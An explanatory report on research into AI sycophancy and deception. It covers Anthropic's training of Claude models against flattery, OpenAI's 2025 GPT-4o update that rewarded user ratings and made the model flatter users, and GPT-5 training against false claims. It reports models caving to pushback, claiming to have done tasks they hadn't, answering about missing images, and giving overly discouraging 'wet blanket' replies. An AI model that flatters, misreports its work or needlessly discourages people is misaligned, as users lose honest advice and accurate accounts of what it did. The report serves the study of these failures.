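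Anthropic identified ways that users had pushed Claude toward sycophancy in real conversations, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It used these patterns to write synthetic conversations about relationships. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution Anthropic wrote for it.

To test the result, the researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them. This test is demanding because the model treats the earlier flattery as its own and tends to stay consistent with it. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, reversed its answer after the person objected.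 Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Sycophancy also fell in other areas of personal advice, although the new scenarios were about relationships. What the model learned from them may have generalized, or an unrelated change to Opus 4.7 may have reduced sycophancy everywhere. Anthropic warns that it can't determine how much the scenarios contributed without a version of the model trained without them. The test conversations also somewhat favor new models, because Anthropic chose ones where older models had failed.

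The guidance study doesn't report whether the new models still accept valid corrections, an ability that resist-only training damaged in the experiments by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. Anthropic has seen a related problem with tone. On 260 replies in conversations where users seemed to have lost touch with reality, Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided sycophancy more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic had trained Haiku to prioritize pushing back, which sometimes made it sound harsh. Opus had similar training with adjustments to soften it, which Anthropic thinks may explain its lower score. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. How a model treats a challenging user evidently depends on both which replies the developer rewards and how often such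 users appear in training.

### When users' ratings became part of the reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

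A simple calculation shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the ratings have a weight w and the main signal has the remaining 1 − w, training favors flattery when

2w > 1 − w

or when w is more than one third. Below that level, the ratings can improve the model in other ways without making it more sycophantic. A slightly higher weight, or a second change that also favors agreement, can then reverse the result. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The other changes included fresher data and better use of memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

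The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. Users in a small trial liked the new model, but the new signal also rewarded user approval, so the trial was unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI's other tests looked good because none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

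This episode is the closest real-world counterpart to the experiments with gameable users, though OpenAI doesn't report that GPT-4o learned to single out vulnerable people. It is mainly evidence about the grader, since OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to a different mix of requests. However, OpenAI didn't test the effect of the ratings separately from the rest of the update.

OpenAI also used the grader to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of such conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are different models, so, as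 with Opus 4.7, these figures don't isolate the effect of one kind of training.

### Requests that cannot be fulfilled

OpenAI changed the user's side more directly to reduce false claims. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, and would answer questions about an image the user hadn't attached. When training GPT-5, OpenAI removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools or set coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome. It rewarded the model for responding that it couldn't do the task.

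| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies to questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive replies when browsing tools fail | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies in coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions the model declines to answer (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks and show the largest improvements. The fourth, a public benchmark of vague, badly posed or unanswerable questions, shows an improvement of only 9 points. The model may have learned to notice missing images and broken tools more than to admit ignorance in general. However, the scales aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI compares two finished models.

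On ordinary requests, an assistant earns the same reward whether it always answers confidently or first checks that the image is there. The incomplete requests separate these two habits, as the added dialogues do in the rude-and-harmful example. This works only if the grader rewards the assistant for saying that the image is missing. If the grader scored any confident answer higher, the same requests would train the assistant to bluff.

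OpenAI has since tried for broader effects by training a model on realistic scenarios designed to bring out beneficial traits. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training scenarios, and these improvements persisted when users applied adversarial pressure. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that good conduct in one kind of conversation can carry over to very different ones. Because the method combines the scenarios with rewards for good conduct, the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed.

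### Real users in place of written tests

Both companies now use real conversations to find problems that their own test prompts miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for misbehavior by examining how users respond to the assistant. Anthropic similarly searches for patterns of pushback, but it looks at pushback as pressure toward a bad reply, while OpenAI uses the user's reaction as a clue that a reply was bad. OpenAI's method should work best for failures that users notice, because a user who welcomes flattery or believes a false claim about a completed booking gives no sign that anything is wrong.

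With another method, Deployment Simulation, OpenAI replays real conversations through a new model before release. It evaluated the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information and excluding users who don't allow their data to be used this way. Replaying real messages avoids the tidy, overly informative style of invented users, and most of the requests are too ordinary to look like a test. But testing for problems that develop over several exchanges, such as a user and an assistant gradually encouraging each other in a false belief, would still require a live or simulated user.
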